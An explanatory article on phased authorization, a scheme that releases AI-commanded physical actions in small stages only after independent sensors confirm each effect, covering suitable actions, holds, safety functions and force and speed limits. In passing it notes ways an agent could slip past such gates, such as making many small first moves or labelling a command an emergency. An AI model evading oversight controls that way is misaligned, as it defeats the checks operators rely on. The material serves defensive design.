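# Phased Authorization of AI-Commanded Physical Actions

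## What phased authorization is

Phased authorization limits what an AI system can do with physical equipment by granting permission for an action in stages. The system gets permission for each further stage only after sensors outside its control have confirmed the effect of the previous one. Suppose an AI agent in a chemical plant has to heat a tank by 20 °C. Ordinarily, it sends a command and the steam valve opens as far as the job requires. Under phased authorization, the agent may at first open the valve only a little. It may open the valve further only after an independent thermometer, which it can neither adjust nor choose, shows the predicted rise within the predicted time.

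Many ordinary faults show up at this point. The tank's temperature doesn't rise if a valve is stuck or the command went to the neighbouring tank, and it rises about twice as fast as calculated if the tank is half empty. The operators learn of the mistake while the tank is still close to its starting temperature.

### The parts of the scheme

The agent first submits a proposal that specifies the action and its predicted effect, such as adjusting a particular valve to change a tank's temperature by a stated number of degrees within a stated time. The prediction must be recorded before anything moves, because an agent could make any reading look like success by writing the prediction afterwards. Each permitted part of the action is a phase, and each phase has an envelope, which is a set of physical limits such as a maximum valve opening, force, speed or duration. The small initial phase is called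 the first move. It happens before anything has been confirmed, so its envelope must be tight enough that the plant can tolerate the move even if the agent is entirely wrong.

Each phase requires a grant, a permission that covers only that phase, expires, and can be used only once. A mechanism outside the AI, called the gate, decides whether to issue the next grant. It compares the prediction with a protected observation of the physical effect, which is a measurement the agent can't change or select. Agreement within set tolerances and a set time counts as confirmation. If the gate refuses or hasn't yet decided, the equipment stays in a hold, a safe condition that the designers chose beforehand. For the tank, the hold may just be a closed valve, but a drone in the air needs a more elaborate one.

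A gate can make two kinds of error: a false release, which permits the next phase even though the previous phase's effect was wrong or unknown, and a false hold, which stops an action that was going correctly. Tighter tolerances generally reduce false releases and increase false holds.

Schrock (2026), in *Outcome Binding for Authorized Actions and Independently Observed Effects*, gives a format for the prediction and the observation. In one of its examples, an industrial site must deliver at least 5 megawatts. The signed authorization contains that prediction and specifies who may report on it: the site's controller can report only that it dispatched the command, while the figure for delivered power must come from a revenue meter under separate control. The meter reads 5.2 megawatts over a five-minute window, so the result is "in bounds". A reading below 5 would be "divergent". If no acceptable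 reading arrives, the result is "indeterminate", which counts as neither success nor failure and does not permit anyone to resend the command blindly. The ban on blind resending is important for physical equipment because the action may have taken place even though the reading is missing.

The gate does not replace the safety function, the separate protective equipment, such as an emergency trip, that brings a plant to a safe state. In *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, a proposal for checking commands to industrial machinery, Das (2026) leaves the trip logic in place and argues that most harmful commands are not extreme enough to trigger a trip. Das gives no figures, but a batch, for example, can spoil at a temperature far below the one that endangers the vessel.

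### Approval, feedback control and rollout

Most controls on AI agents apply before the agent acts. Zagarella's *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* describes current agent governance as largely permitting or blocking an action when the agent attempts it. Das's scheme is a strict version of this. In one example, an agent may write a setpoint (the target value a controller works to reach) of 8.0 bar to one named pressure controller, once, within five seconds. The last software component before the hardware compares the live command with the authorized one and rejects a setpoint of 18.0 bar, a different controller, or a second use. If the command matches, the component drives the output and records the result, which ends the sequence. Every check would still pass if 8.0 bar were the wrong pressure for the vessel's contents that day.

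*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a system should issue an execution grant for one exact action that an AI has proposed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested the single-use rule on simulated financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant produced exactly one success. They state that their profile does not establish whether the evidence was true, whether the equipment carried out the action faithfully, or whether the outcome was correct.

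Adding sensors to the approval is of limited help. Schrock's August 2026 version of *Model-to-Matter*, a proposal for laboratories and factories that carry out operations designed by an AI model, requires a sensor network outside the executor's control to certify the state of the equipment before anything starts. Schrock notes that this does not show that the state will stay the same through execution. The sensors also measure only the starting conditions, which can be perfect even if the action is wrong. Phased authorization uses this kind of approval for each phase, but makes the approval for a later phase depend on a measurement of what the earlier phase did.

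*It's Not Just What Agents Can Do* (2026) gives a close parallel from software, a policy rule under which an agent may delete source records only when the backup's status is "verified". The logic is the same, but a program can compare a backup with its original exactly, while a heated tank's temperature has to be read from a thermometer, with some error and delay.

Phased authorization and feedback control both measure and adjust, but they respond differently when an expected change doesn't appear. The standard industrial controller, called PID after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula, reads the temperature at short intervals and moves the valve to shrink the gap between the reading and the setpoint. It can use the valve's full range from the start. If the reading fails to rise, the gap persists, so the integral term grows and the controller opens the valve wider.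 This is the right response if the feed is cold, but it is dangerous if the thermometer has come loose. A gate does not let the valve open further until a rise is confirmed.

The two can work together at different levels. Das intends the command check only for supervised and agent commands, not for the inner control loop, because a network check does not belong in a task that repeats every 10 milliseconds. In the tank, a PID controller can keep regulating the temperature while the gate limits how high the agent may set the setpoint.

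Gradual rollout of a product works on a larger scale than phased authorization. A company that ships a new robot to one warehouse, then to ten, gathers evidence over months and many thousands of actions, and decides at each step how widely to use the product. (Das would introduce the command check itself this way, starting with a single interface and expanding zone by zone.) This evidence gives a failure rate. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Rollout data cannot show which 100 movements those will be, whereas a gate tests the individual action in progress.

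### Why commands from AI raise the need

Human operators also issue wrong commands, but speed is one reason to treat AI differently. Das (2026), in *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet*, points out that people used to act slowly enough for review and manual intervention to catch errors, whereas an agent can issue commands within milliseconds, in loops that run thousands of times an hour. Even an agent that has valid credentials and is neither hostile nor compromised may be "simply wrong" about the current situation.

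The number of machines open to such errors is growing from a small base. Rachman and colleagues estimate that there are around 5 million industrial robots, and most deployed robots still belong to an older, single-purpose generation. But shipments of humanoid robots are projected to reach 82,000 in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Rachman and colleagues describe general-purpose frontier models as astonishingly able to run robots, and the more versatile AI robots as still glitchy.

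The other part of the argument is about how these systems fail. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews eleven bodies of research, from robot models to control theory, and finds that none of them alone provides a complete check between a model's output and the hardware. Its author is founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this business, and so has a commercial interest in such a gap existing. The paper is a literature review with a formal framework and contains no experiments. Its central point, that the probability a model assigns to an action is not evidence that the action is safe, does not depend on the author's position. A sensor may have drifted, something may block the camera's view, or conditions may differ from those in the training data. The model may also wrongly infer that a surface can bear weight or that a path is open. In all these cases the system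 keeps running and raises no alarm.

Or's example is a warehouse robot told to move to a pallet. It travels at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react, and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres to stop. Because its view is blocked, the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clearance, but its outdated map shows a free aisle. The planner proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions passes it because fetching a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller may also accept the shortcut if it treats the map as valid.

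To describe such cases Or defines an *authorization event*. This is the record of one decision about one proposed action: what the system had observed, the action, the estimated state of the world, the constraints in force, the evidence about the reliability of that estimate, the decision itself, and the fallback. The decision may be to authorize, modify or block the action, to switch to a fallback, or to refer the matter to a human. A *silent physical-action failure* occurs when the system authorizes an action that the true state of the world would not have allowed, or authorizes it without sufficient evidence. In a formula:

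$$F = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \rho = \text{authorize} \ \text{ and } \ (M = 0 \ \text{ or } \ V = 0)$$

Here *ρ* is the decision. *M* is 1 if the action would pass when judged against the true state, *V* is 1 if the evidence is sufficient, and *F* is 1 if there is a silent failure. Each of these three is otherwise 0.

The term *V* makes the definition stricter than it may look. A robot that drives blind down an aisle fails this standard even if the aisle happens to be empty, and a false release includes the case where the previous effect was merely unknown. The term *M* is harder to apply because it refers to the true state, which nobody knows at the moment of decision. Or's conservative remedy is to consider every state consistent with the evidence and authorize the action only if it satisfies the constraints in all of them.

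Large actions will often fail that test where small ones pass. At 0.5 metres per second, the same formula gives the robot a stopping distance of about 0.40 metres, which is within the 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, so it could make a short, slow first move. Similarly, a slight opening of the steam valve could pass when the contents of the tank are uncertain. The measured effect of the small action rules out some of the states that were possible before, and a larger action may then pass. The main advantage of phased authorization over a better check beforehand is that part of the evidence about the true state comes from acting on it, at a scale where an error is tolerable.

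### Standing in 2026

The parts of the scheme are old engineering practice. Test pilots, process engineers, and reactor and accelerator operators were raising speed, load or power in steps, and measuring between steps, long before any AI system issued commands. Attempts to write such rules for AI commands are new, and there is little literature on them.

Much of it consists of Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. A draft expires after six months at most unless its author renews it, and the IETF says it may be cited only as work in progress. *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison and Whiteside, 2026) is one such draft, as are those by Schrock, Das and Zagarella. Under its profile, industrial equipment refuses an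 agent's command unless the command carries proof of which agent sent it, which person the agent was acting for, and that person's authorization for this action on this asset.

None of these drafts is an adopted standard. In July 2026 the IETF's public tracker listed Morrison's earlier version and Schrock's *Model-to-Matter* as individual drafts with no stream, meaning they had no assigned publication route. The agenda of an IETF session for new proposals that month included a fifteen-minute presentation on authorization evidence for high-risk actions, but this was not an endorsement. Several authors also have a stake in the outcome. Schrock writes for a company called EMILIA Protocol, and Das describes the execution-finality concept as patent-pending.

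The closest published match to phased authorization is a short passage in the 21 July version of *Model-to-Matter* (Schrock, 2026). It allows an ordered programme in which a stage becomes eligible only after the preceding stage's receipts are complete. However, a receipt in that version need not contain an independent measurement, and the executor's own statement of the effect proves only what the executor signed. The August version adds independent observers of the outcome but drops the passage on stages, and it treats any repeat or clean-up as a new action that needs fresh evidence. Combining the two versions would give something very close to the scheme for the tank. Schrock reports software tests and synthetic demonstrations but no laboratory deployment, and the July version forbids using the profile as the only control on a safety-critical physical effect.

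## Deciding which actions can be started small

The heated tank suits phased authorization because its steam valve opens gradually, a small temperature rise is a fair guide to a larger one, and closing the valve leaves the contents safe. Many actions lack at least one of these properties. Before building a gate, designers can apply five tests, in order, to find out whether an action has them. Most of the evidence behind the tests comes from power engineering and simulated robots. The main evidence from AI-commanded machines in service comes from one robotaxi fleet.

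### Can the action be done in part?

Some actions have no small version. The circuit breaker that connects a generator to the grid is either open or closed, and closing it has its full effect at once. According to SEL, a maker of protective relays, the generator must match the grid in voltage, frequency and phase angle (how far its voltage wave leads or lags the grid's) when the breaker closes. Otherwise the grid jerks the rotor into alignment. Electrical Engineering Portal, a trade website, reports that instruments at a large coal plant measured 150% of full-load torque on the shaft after a generator was connected only 12 degrees out of phase.

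A drone can't start a parcel drop small, because it can't stop the parcel halfway down, whatever its sensors detect. An action can also take effect suddenly even when the command is applied gradually. If a robot pushes a heavy crate with slowly increasing force, the crate stays still until the force overcomes static friction, and then it lurches.

For a breaker, engineers check the conditions before closing instead of starting small. This fails if every check relies on the same faulty input. At the Canadian utility BC Hydro, a generator was connected to the grid 180 degrees out of phase, and the staff did not notice. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) traces the event to a wiring error that inverted the reference voltage. One circuit supplied that voltage to the automatic synchronizer, the operators' display and the relay that should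 have blocked a bad closing, so the same error affected all three. IEEE PSRC, a committee of power-system protection engineers, describes a growing number of reports of out-of-phase closings that damaged generators and transformers.

### Does the small effect predict the large one?

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Mars rover Spirit broke through a sulphate crust in 2009 and sank in, and how months of recovery commands failed to free it. A crust can carry a wheel for one metre and collapse in the next, so a short successful drive is poor evidence about a longer one. The response is nonlinear, staying small up to some point and then changing abruptly, as it does in runaway chemical reactions.

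Lifting is better suited to starting small. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) recommends that a robot raise an unfamiliar object a few millimetres to estimate its load, tilt it to feel whether anything shifts inside, or press it gently to measure its stiffness. An object weighs the same at three millimetres as at one metre, but a short lift doesn't show whether the bottom of a box will hold for the whole journey.

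The prediction also depends on a model of how the small effect relates to the large one, and that model may be wrong. *Audit Before You Commit* (Abouagour and Min, 2026) studied a robot that taps a surface a few times to locate a hole and then inserts a peg once. In simulation, the taps greatly reduced failures, from 87% without taps to about 26% with five in one set of trials. But as the taps accumulated, the robot also became more likely to rule out the hole's true position, which it did in 5.5% of trials after one tap and 16.9% after eight.

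The failures came from one wrong number in the robot's model. The hole had a bevelled edge, and the probe slid down it into the hole from 2.1 mm further out than the model allowed. Each time this happened, the robot discarded the correct answer. Correcting the number cut failures after eight taps from 35.4% to 11.2% on fresh trials.

Abouagour and Min also tried letting the robot proceed only when its confidence was high enough. When the threshold let 60% of trials proceed, these confident errors were four times as common among the approved trials as among the rejected ones. A gate that relies on the commanding system's own confidence would therefore have allowed many of the wrong insertions. In tests with a physical arm and a roomier hole, the tool went in on 19 of 26 attempts after one tap and on all 24 attempts after five, so the method can work when the model is right.

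A trial that does predict the full action may still not be worth the time. *D-World* (2026), on robot planning, gives a threshold for this. If *q* is the probability that the risky step succeeds without a trial, trying first saves time on average when

$$q < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{probe}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}$$

where the two costs are the time that a trial takes and the time that a failure wastes. With a 5-second trial and a 60-second failure, the robot should try first unless it is more than about 92% sure. The formula counts only time. If a failure could injure someone, the cost of failure is so large that the trial is nearly always worth making.

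### Does the effect show before more harm can build up?

Huang and colleagues simulated a lunar outpost where the effect of an action can be delayed. A power unit has tripped, and a rover presses the reset button. If a module inside the unit is faulty, the unit trips again after 3 seconds. If the unit overheated because a radiator shutter is closed, it trips again after 30 seconds. A gate that checked for power after 10 seconds would detect the failed reset in the first case but wrongly confirm the reset in the second.

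Waiting longer solves this only if the equipment can be stopped during the wait. Otherwise the flow, heating or movement continues, and the effect not yet measured is its rate multiplied by the delay. If a pump adds 2 litres of chemical a minute and the analyser downstream takes 10 minutes to respond, 20 litres are already in the water when the first reading arrives. The pump has to stop after each small dose and stay off for longer than the delay.

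A late effect can also lead an agent to repeat a command without checking whether the first one worked, which can double a dose, as *Physical AI* (2026) warns. The agent may mistake a slow reading for a failed first command. An action fails this test if nobody knows how long its effect takes to appear.

### Can the system hold or retreat after the first move?

A gate is useful only if refusing the next phase leaves the equipment in a safe state. Huang and colleagues define an irreversible action as one after which no sequence of the rover's reversible actions can restore the earlier state. Their example is pulling a power module out of a live unit, which permanently damages the connector. Even a cautious first tug does this damage, so a gate before the second tug would not prevent it.

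The method treats the AI planner as untrusted. The rover may try a reversible action on an unverified assumption, since a mistake would only lose time, but it may take an irreversible action only after measurements have verified every precondition. In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, the method never took an irreversible action on a false precondition, while a rule that always acted on assumptions did so in 7% of trials. The method's median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that verified everything before every action. The safety result assumes that the measurements are correct, as it would for any gate.

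Reversing the machine doesn't necessarily reverse the effect. *Physical AI* describes a robot whose grip slips while it is unscrewing the cap of a vial. Moving the arm back does not put the cap back, and the threads may be partly disengaged. Das similarly writes that once an industrial command has changed the output, rollback is "a process, not a protocol". Abouagour and Min's results rest on the assumption that the robot can restore the starting conditions after each tap.

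Standing still can also be unsafe. In December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the local fleet at about 1,000 cars and warned that hundreds of stopped vehicles could block emergency responders after an earthquake or fire. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

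A hold that is only a nuisance when one car waits at a junction can close a district when hundreds wait at once. Designers therefore have to assess a hold for the largest number of machines that might enter it together and the longest time an answer might take. They have to assess retreat just as carefully, since in the 2023 Cruise collision, also in San Francisco, a robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while trying to pull over.

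### Is the worst result of the first move tolerable?

To find the worst result, designers should assume that the agent is wrong about the tank, the direction or the contents. For some mistakes, no move is small enough to be safe. Opening a valve even slightly releases chlorine gas if it lets acid into a bleach tank.

Repeating a tolerable action can also add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose a robot grinds 0.05 mm off a shaft at each pass. The sensors confirm every pass as predicted, but after twenty passes the shaft is a millimetre too thin. Checking each phase only against its own prediction cannot detect an error in the total. IET EngX, the blog of a British engineering institution, describes the same pattern in office automation, where the first few actions of a faulty bulk update look fine and the problem becomes visible around the thousandth. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's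 Modern War Institute, says that in military systems each action may look permissible even though the sequence causes harm.

An agent that abandons each action after the first move and starts another never has to pass a gate. It could, for example, open fifty valves slightly. Any assessment of the worst result therefore has to cover all the first moves that the agent, or a whole fleet of agents, can make before anyone intervenes. This usually requires a limit on their accumulated effect.

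### When delay is the danger

Emergency braking passes some of the tests, because a car can brake partially and the deceleration appears almost at once. But the hazard is already present, and the car gets closer to it while braking is limited. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops from 50 km/h in about 12 metres, by the braking part of the formula that Or applies to the warehouse robot. If a gate allowed only a quarter of that braking for the first half second, while it confirmed that the brakes worked, the car would need about 17 metres.

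Emergency cooling, pressure relief and fire suppression raise the same difficulty. A hold usually keeps equipment safe, but withholding these actions leaves the danger in place. The safety function should therefore carry them out at full strength, using its own measurements. The gate is for commands that move equipment away from a safe state.

Designers must decide in advance which response is safe in a given situation. Braking is right when a child runs into the road, but an unnecessary full stop on a motorway can cause a collision. The safety function should have its own trigger, so that an AI agent can't bypass the gate by labelling its command an emergency.

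### Whether safety functions should check credentials

Two Internet-Drafts of August 2026 disagree about how far controls on agents may extend to safety equipment. Morrison and Whiteside argue that a safety function must never depend on checking an agent's credentials. Their scheme refuses any agent command it cannot verify, even if the only obstacle is an unreachable server, but it exempts emergency shutdowns, hardware interlocks and protective relays acting on their own criteria. A shutdown that had to wait for an identity check would be unavailable whenever the identity system failed, and a plant must be able to protect itself even with every network down.

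They oppose the proposal in Sharif's *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). Each agent carries a signed "passport" with a trust level from 0 to 4, and a gateway checks whether that level is high enough for the command. Safety-critical commands need level 4, which requires cryptographic keys bound to hardware. In one example, a compromised agent with level 1 tries to open a safety relief valve, and the gateway refuses and raises an alarm. For emergency-shutdown commands in oil and gas, Sharif requires both level 4 and verification by two gateways.

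Sharif's reason is that a safety system is unsafe if it accepts commands from anyone on the network. Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, has no authentication, and in the 2017 TRITON attack intruders sent unsigned commands to a safety controller. In Sharif's design, a gateway that fails blocks all traffic, a backup must take over within 100 milliseconds, and safety-critical systems must have a hardware bypass that someone activates with a physical key.

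The two positions are closer than they first appear. An ordinary spring-loaded relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the gateway does. Sharif's example concerns a remote command to open one, which could vent the vessel unnecessarily. Morrison and Whiteside would check that command too. Their scheme covers emergency stops and requires a named person's signature for any change of state with safety consequences. They protect the plant's own automatic trips, which are different from trips requested by an agent.

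The main disagreement is over what the safety function may depend on. Sharif sets a minimum trust level for "all safety function inputs" for the lowest grade of safety system and higher levels for higher grades. Read literally, this would make a shutdown system ignore a pressure sensor whose passport had expired. Morrison and Whiteside have the stronger argument, because the key-operated bypass helps only if somebody reaches it in time. Established practice also supports them. ISASecure, a certification body for industrial security, cites the ISA/IEC 62443 rule that security measures must not adversely affect essential functions, including safety functions, unless a risk assessment supports it.

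Sharif's concern still applies to commands that disable, reset or reconfigure safety equipment. Those commands should get the strictest checks, since no emergency requires an AI agent to switch off a trip. Under phased authorization, the trip must still work when the gate has no power, no network and no valid grants.

### What to use instead

The best alternative is often a different action with the same purpose. A drone can lower a parcel on a winch instead of dropping it, which gives the gate something to measure and a point at which to stop. Huang and colleagues class removing a power module as irreversible when the unit is live but reversible when it is switched off. If the outpost can spare the power, switching the unit off first makes the removal suitable for starting small.

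Simulation takes few resources and harms nothing, but its results reflect any errors in its model. Abouagour and Min rebuilt their insertion task in two more physics simulators. The correction that had worked in the original simulator reduced failures from 30.7% to 10.9% in the second. It did not help in the third, where failures went from 47.4% to 53.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Simulation is better for finding flaws in a plan than for proving that the plan will work, particularly when the result depends on contact, friction or fracture.

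A trial on a dummy load runs the real equipment with nothing valuable connected, which can reveal wiring and timing faults that a simulator leaves out. The changeover to live operation carries its own risk. Energy Central's *Catastrophic Generation Event Analysis* describes a power plant that was commissioning a new generator breaker and had been running dummy synchronizations. During the transition to manual synchronization, someone turned a switch to "remote" and the breaker closed out of phase because a shorted fault recorder input sent current to the closing coil. A dummy trial therefore has to include the switches, recorders and signal paths used in the live action, and the changeover needs its own check.

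Human approval suits actions that are rare, important and indivisible. The person has to approve the whole action, including its worst outcome, because there is no later phase at which to reconsider. Under Morrison and Whiteside's rules, if nobody can tell whether an approved action took effect, a retry needs a fresh human decision. Approval also takes time. In Huang and colleagues' outpost, an answer from Earth takes about 308 seconds and Earth drops below the horizon 925 seconds after the mission starts, so the rover must ask within the first 616 seconds to get an answer. IET EngX adds that if everything needs approval, approval becomes routine and stops being a safeguard.

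The last option is not to act. *SafeCommit* (2026), which concerns AI agents in general, distinguishes three forms: defer when better evidence may arrive later, escalate when someone else must approve, and abstain when no safe action seems achievable. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that a robot in doubt prefer reversible or information-gathering actions, and ask for help or refuse when necessary. Refusal is a good default for an optional action, but the San Francisco blackout shows its limit, since a car already in the junction can no longer refuse to enter it.

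The table applies the five tests to eight actions. The answers assume ordinary conditions, and a particular site could change them.

| Action | Possible in part? | Small predicts large? | Shows in time? | Can hold or retreat? | First move tolerable? | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant: heat a tank of stable liquid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, close the valve | Yes | Phases |
| Robot: lift a box of unknown weight | Yes | Yes for weight, no for a weak base | Yes | Yes, set it down | Yes | Phases, with the box kept low |
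| Drone: climb in uncertain wind | Yes | Partly, wind changes with height | Yes | Yes, while the battery lasts | Yes, over clear ground | Phases, with a reserve for landing |
| Plant: dose water with a chemical | Yes | Usually | Only if the pump stops between doses | Hold only, the dose stays in | Yes, if the dose is small | Phases with long waits and a cap on the total |
| Vehicle: cross a junction with dark signals | Only up to the stop line | Partly | Yes | Before entry, not in the middle | Yes, at walking pace | Creep to the line, then one decision to cross |
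| Plant: connect a generator to the grid | No | No | No | No | No, if out of phase | Independent checks, a dummy trial and human approval |
| Drone: drop a parcel | No | No | No | No | Only over empty ground | Lower it on a winch, or refuse |
| Vehicle: brake for a person in the road | Yes | Yes | No, the hazard is already close | No, waiting is the danger | No, weak braking may be fatal | Safety function at full strength, without a gate |

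## Setting physical limits on the first move

An action that passes the five tests still needs numerical limits. To set them, the people responsible for the equipment first decide what harm they could accept if the first move turned out to be completely wrong, such as a litre of water on the floor or a batch that is slightly too warm. They then identify the physical quantity that causes the harm and calculate how large it can be without exceeding what they could accept. The table gives illustrative cases.

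| Limited quantity | Harm it keeps small | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Breaking or crushing | A seal tears at 80 newtons (N). If the true force can be twice the commanded force, the command must stay below 40 N. |
| Speed | Collision for lack of stopping room | The warehouse robot below |
| Kinetic energy | Damage on impact | A 100 kg robot carries 72 joules at 1.2 m/s and 8 joules at 0.4 m/s. |
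| Stored energy | Damage from a sudden release | A 10 kg load releases about 98 joules if it falls 1 metre, and 0.3 joules if it falls 3 mm. |
| Displacement | Contact with something nearby | A part has 5 mm of free space. If the arm can overshoot by 2 mm, the move must be shorter than 3 mm. |
| Volume | Overdose or spill | A tank of water tolerates 2 g of a chemical. At 10 g per litre, the first dose can be at most 0.2 litres. |
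| Area | A spoiled surface | The owner can afford to strip and repaint 0.1 m² of wall, so the robot sprays no more than that. |
| Duration | Build-up of heat | A 3-kilowatt heater that runs for 60 seconds warms 100 kg of water by about 0.4 °C. |

Most moves need several of these limits at once. A slow arm can still crush a hand because its motors keep pushing after contact, so a speed limit also needs a force limit. A trickle of water will flood a room if it runs all night, so a limit on flow also needs a limit on duration or total volume. Reducing speed is especially effective against impacts because kinetic energy, ½*mv*², is proportional to the square of speed, so an arm moving at a third of the speed has a ninth of the energy.

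### A speed limit for the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot described earlier has 0.8 metres of reliable clearance and needs 0.95 metres to stop. Or calculates the stopping distance as

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act, and *a* the braking deceleration. At 1.2 m/s the robot covers 0.30 metres during the 0.25-second delay and another 0.45 metres while braking at 1.6 m/s². The safety margin adds 0.20 metres. At 0.4 m/s the three terms are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 metres, so the robot needs only 0.35 metres.

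The formula allows any speed up to about 1.04 m/s in this aisle, but a first move at 0.4 m/s leaves room for error in the estimates of delay and braking. If a wet floor halved the deceleration and a busy computer doubled the delay, the robot would need about 1.4 metres to stop from 1.04 m/s and would hit the obstacle. From 0.4 m/s, it would need 0.5 metres and stop in time.

The envelope must also limit how far the robot travels. The formula covers only motion after a stop is triggered, but the robot uses up clearance before then. With 0.8 metres available and 0.5 metres reserved for a bad stop, it may travel 0.3 metres, which takes 0.75 seconds at 0.4 m/s. The clearance figure must also allow for measurement error, which can be done by subtracting the uncertainty from the estimated clearance before comparing it with the stopping distance.

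### Limited commands can have large effects

A limit on a command restricts what the AI system may request, but the harm depends on what the equipment then does. A heater that warms 100 kg of water by 0.4 °C in 60 seconds warms 10 kg by more than 4 °C in the same time. A valve opened by a fixed amount passes about 40% more water if the pressure across it doubles.

*Software Enabled Control*, an older book on control software, describes a simulated unmanned helicopter that received a command to pitch at 0.4 radians per second while travelling at 85 knots. Its load limits were +2 g and −0.5 g, and the manoeuvre clearly exceeded them. The load in a pull-up is usually approximated as 1 + *vω*/*g*, where *v* is the speed and *ω* is the pitch rate. The command therefore produces about 2.8 g at 85 knots but only 1.4 g at 20 knots, so a single cap on the pitch rate would be either unsafe at high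 speed or needlessly strict at low speed. The designers instead built a system that used a neural network to predict the load and continually recalculated how far the controls could move. This system kept the simulated helicopter within its limits.

A prediction of this kind is a weaker basis for a first move, which takes place before anyone has confirmed that the prediction fits the day's conditions. The calculation should assume the worst credible response instead. Or's conservative check, which requires an action to be acceptable in every state consistent with the evidence, takes this form:

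$$\max_{s \in U} \ \max_{k} \ c_k(a, s) \le 0$$

Here *U* is the set of states consistent with the evidence, and *c*ₖ(*a*, *s*) is the amount by which action *a* would exceed limit *k* if the true state were *s*. For the heater, *U* might contain every water level from 10% to full, so the heater may run only as long as the limits allow for a tank that is 10% full.

A response is credible if the equipment can physically produce it and nothing independent prevents it. A pump set to 10% speed can run at 100% if its drive fails, so the calculation should use the full flow unless something else, such as a narrow pipe, restricts it. German accident insurers apply the same principle to robots in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). Testers measuring how hard a robot can hit a person must ignore force and speed limits that are not safety functions, either by switching them off or by assuming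 the maximum possible force, speed and range.

Sometimes no useful first move would be safe in the worst case. The designers can then reduce the uncertainty, for instance by measuring the water level first, or fit a device that makes the worst response impossible.

### Limits for robots near people

The best-documented limits concern contact between robots and people. They come from conventional industrial robots, but they apply equally under AI command because an injury depends on the force and not on who ordered the movement. The main standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain its new division of robots into two classes. A Class I robot must meet three conditions:

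- its moving parts weigh at most 10 kg
- its tool moves at no more than 250 mm per second
- it can exert a force of no more than 50 N

Manufacturers must judge all three by the robot's maximum capability, ignoring any safety functions. A powerful arm that software limits to 50 N therefore belongs to Class II. The standard also requires Class II robots to have a slower "reduced speed" mode of 250 mm per second.

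The 50 N figure is based on a University of Mainz study of the threshold at which pressure becomes painful. Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 N is below that threshold for every body area studied. Applied over 0.5 cm², it produces 100 N/cm², which is also below the threshold. They point out that one part of the standard uses 0.5 cm² and another uses 1 cm², and ask for clarification.

A robot at the Class I limits for mass and speed has only about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, but the classification leaves out the tool. If the arm holds a blade that touches skin over one square millimetre, 50 N produces 5,000 N/cm², fifty times the pressure in the standard's calculation. Limits on a first move near a person therefore need to account for the tool and anything the robot is carrying.

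Stronger robots may share space with people if safety functions keep any contact within limits. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, ISO 10218-2:2025 sets separate limits for pressure, which matters most at sharp edges, and force, which matters most for broad or padded surfaces. It also distinguishes between clamping a body part and pushing one that can move away. In guidance that predates the revision, DGUV treats exceeding either the force or the pressure limit as a failure. It finds that clamping of the hands and lower arms usually determines the design, and it rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx.

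*Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from the insurers' research institute IFA, lists some limits for brief impacts. In its example, an engineer lets the robot strike a padded, spring-mounted sensor that imitates part of the body. For the back of the hand, the readings must not exceed a force of 250 N and a pressure of 205 N/cm² on a sensor with a stiffness of 75 N/mm. For the arm, they must not exceed 150 N and 145 N/cm² on a softer sensor of 25 N/mm. If a reading is too high, the engineer can slow the robot and measure again until every reading is within its limit.

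A rough calculation gives a starting point for the speed limit. The spring and pad for the hand test together act like one spring with a stiffness *k* of about 48 N/mm, and compressing it until the force *F* reaches 250 N takes *F*²/2*k*, or about 0.66 joules. A robot with an effective moving mass of 10 kg has that much energy at 0.36 m/s, and one of 20 kg at 0.26 m/s. The true limit will usually be lower because the motors keep pushing briefly after contact, so the measurement is necessary. IFA says its own table gives only idealised reference values.

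These limits may change again. *Collaborative safety*, a project listing by the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a new ISO document on biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, which covers contact with moving machine parts in general, limits energy as well as force, with a cap of 0.18 joules per square centimetre for its mildest group of impacts.

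### Limits built into the hardware

An envelope is of little use if the AI system can exceed it, so something outside the AI has to enforce it. The most dependable enforcement is equipment that can't exceed it. A small motor limits force, an end stop limits travel, and a narrow opening in a pipe limits flow. A measuring chamber that holds one dose limits the volume delivered, no matter how long the pump runs.

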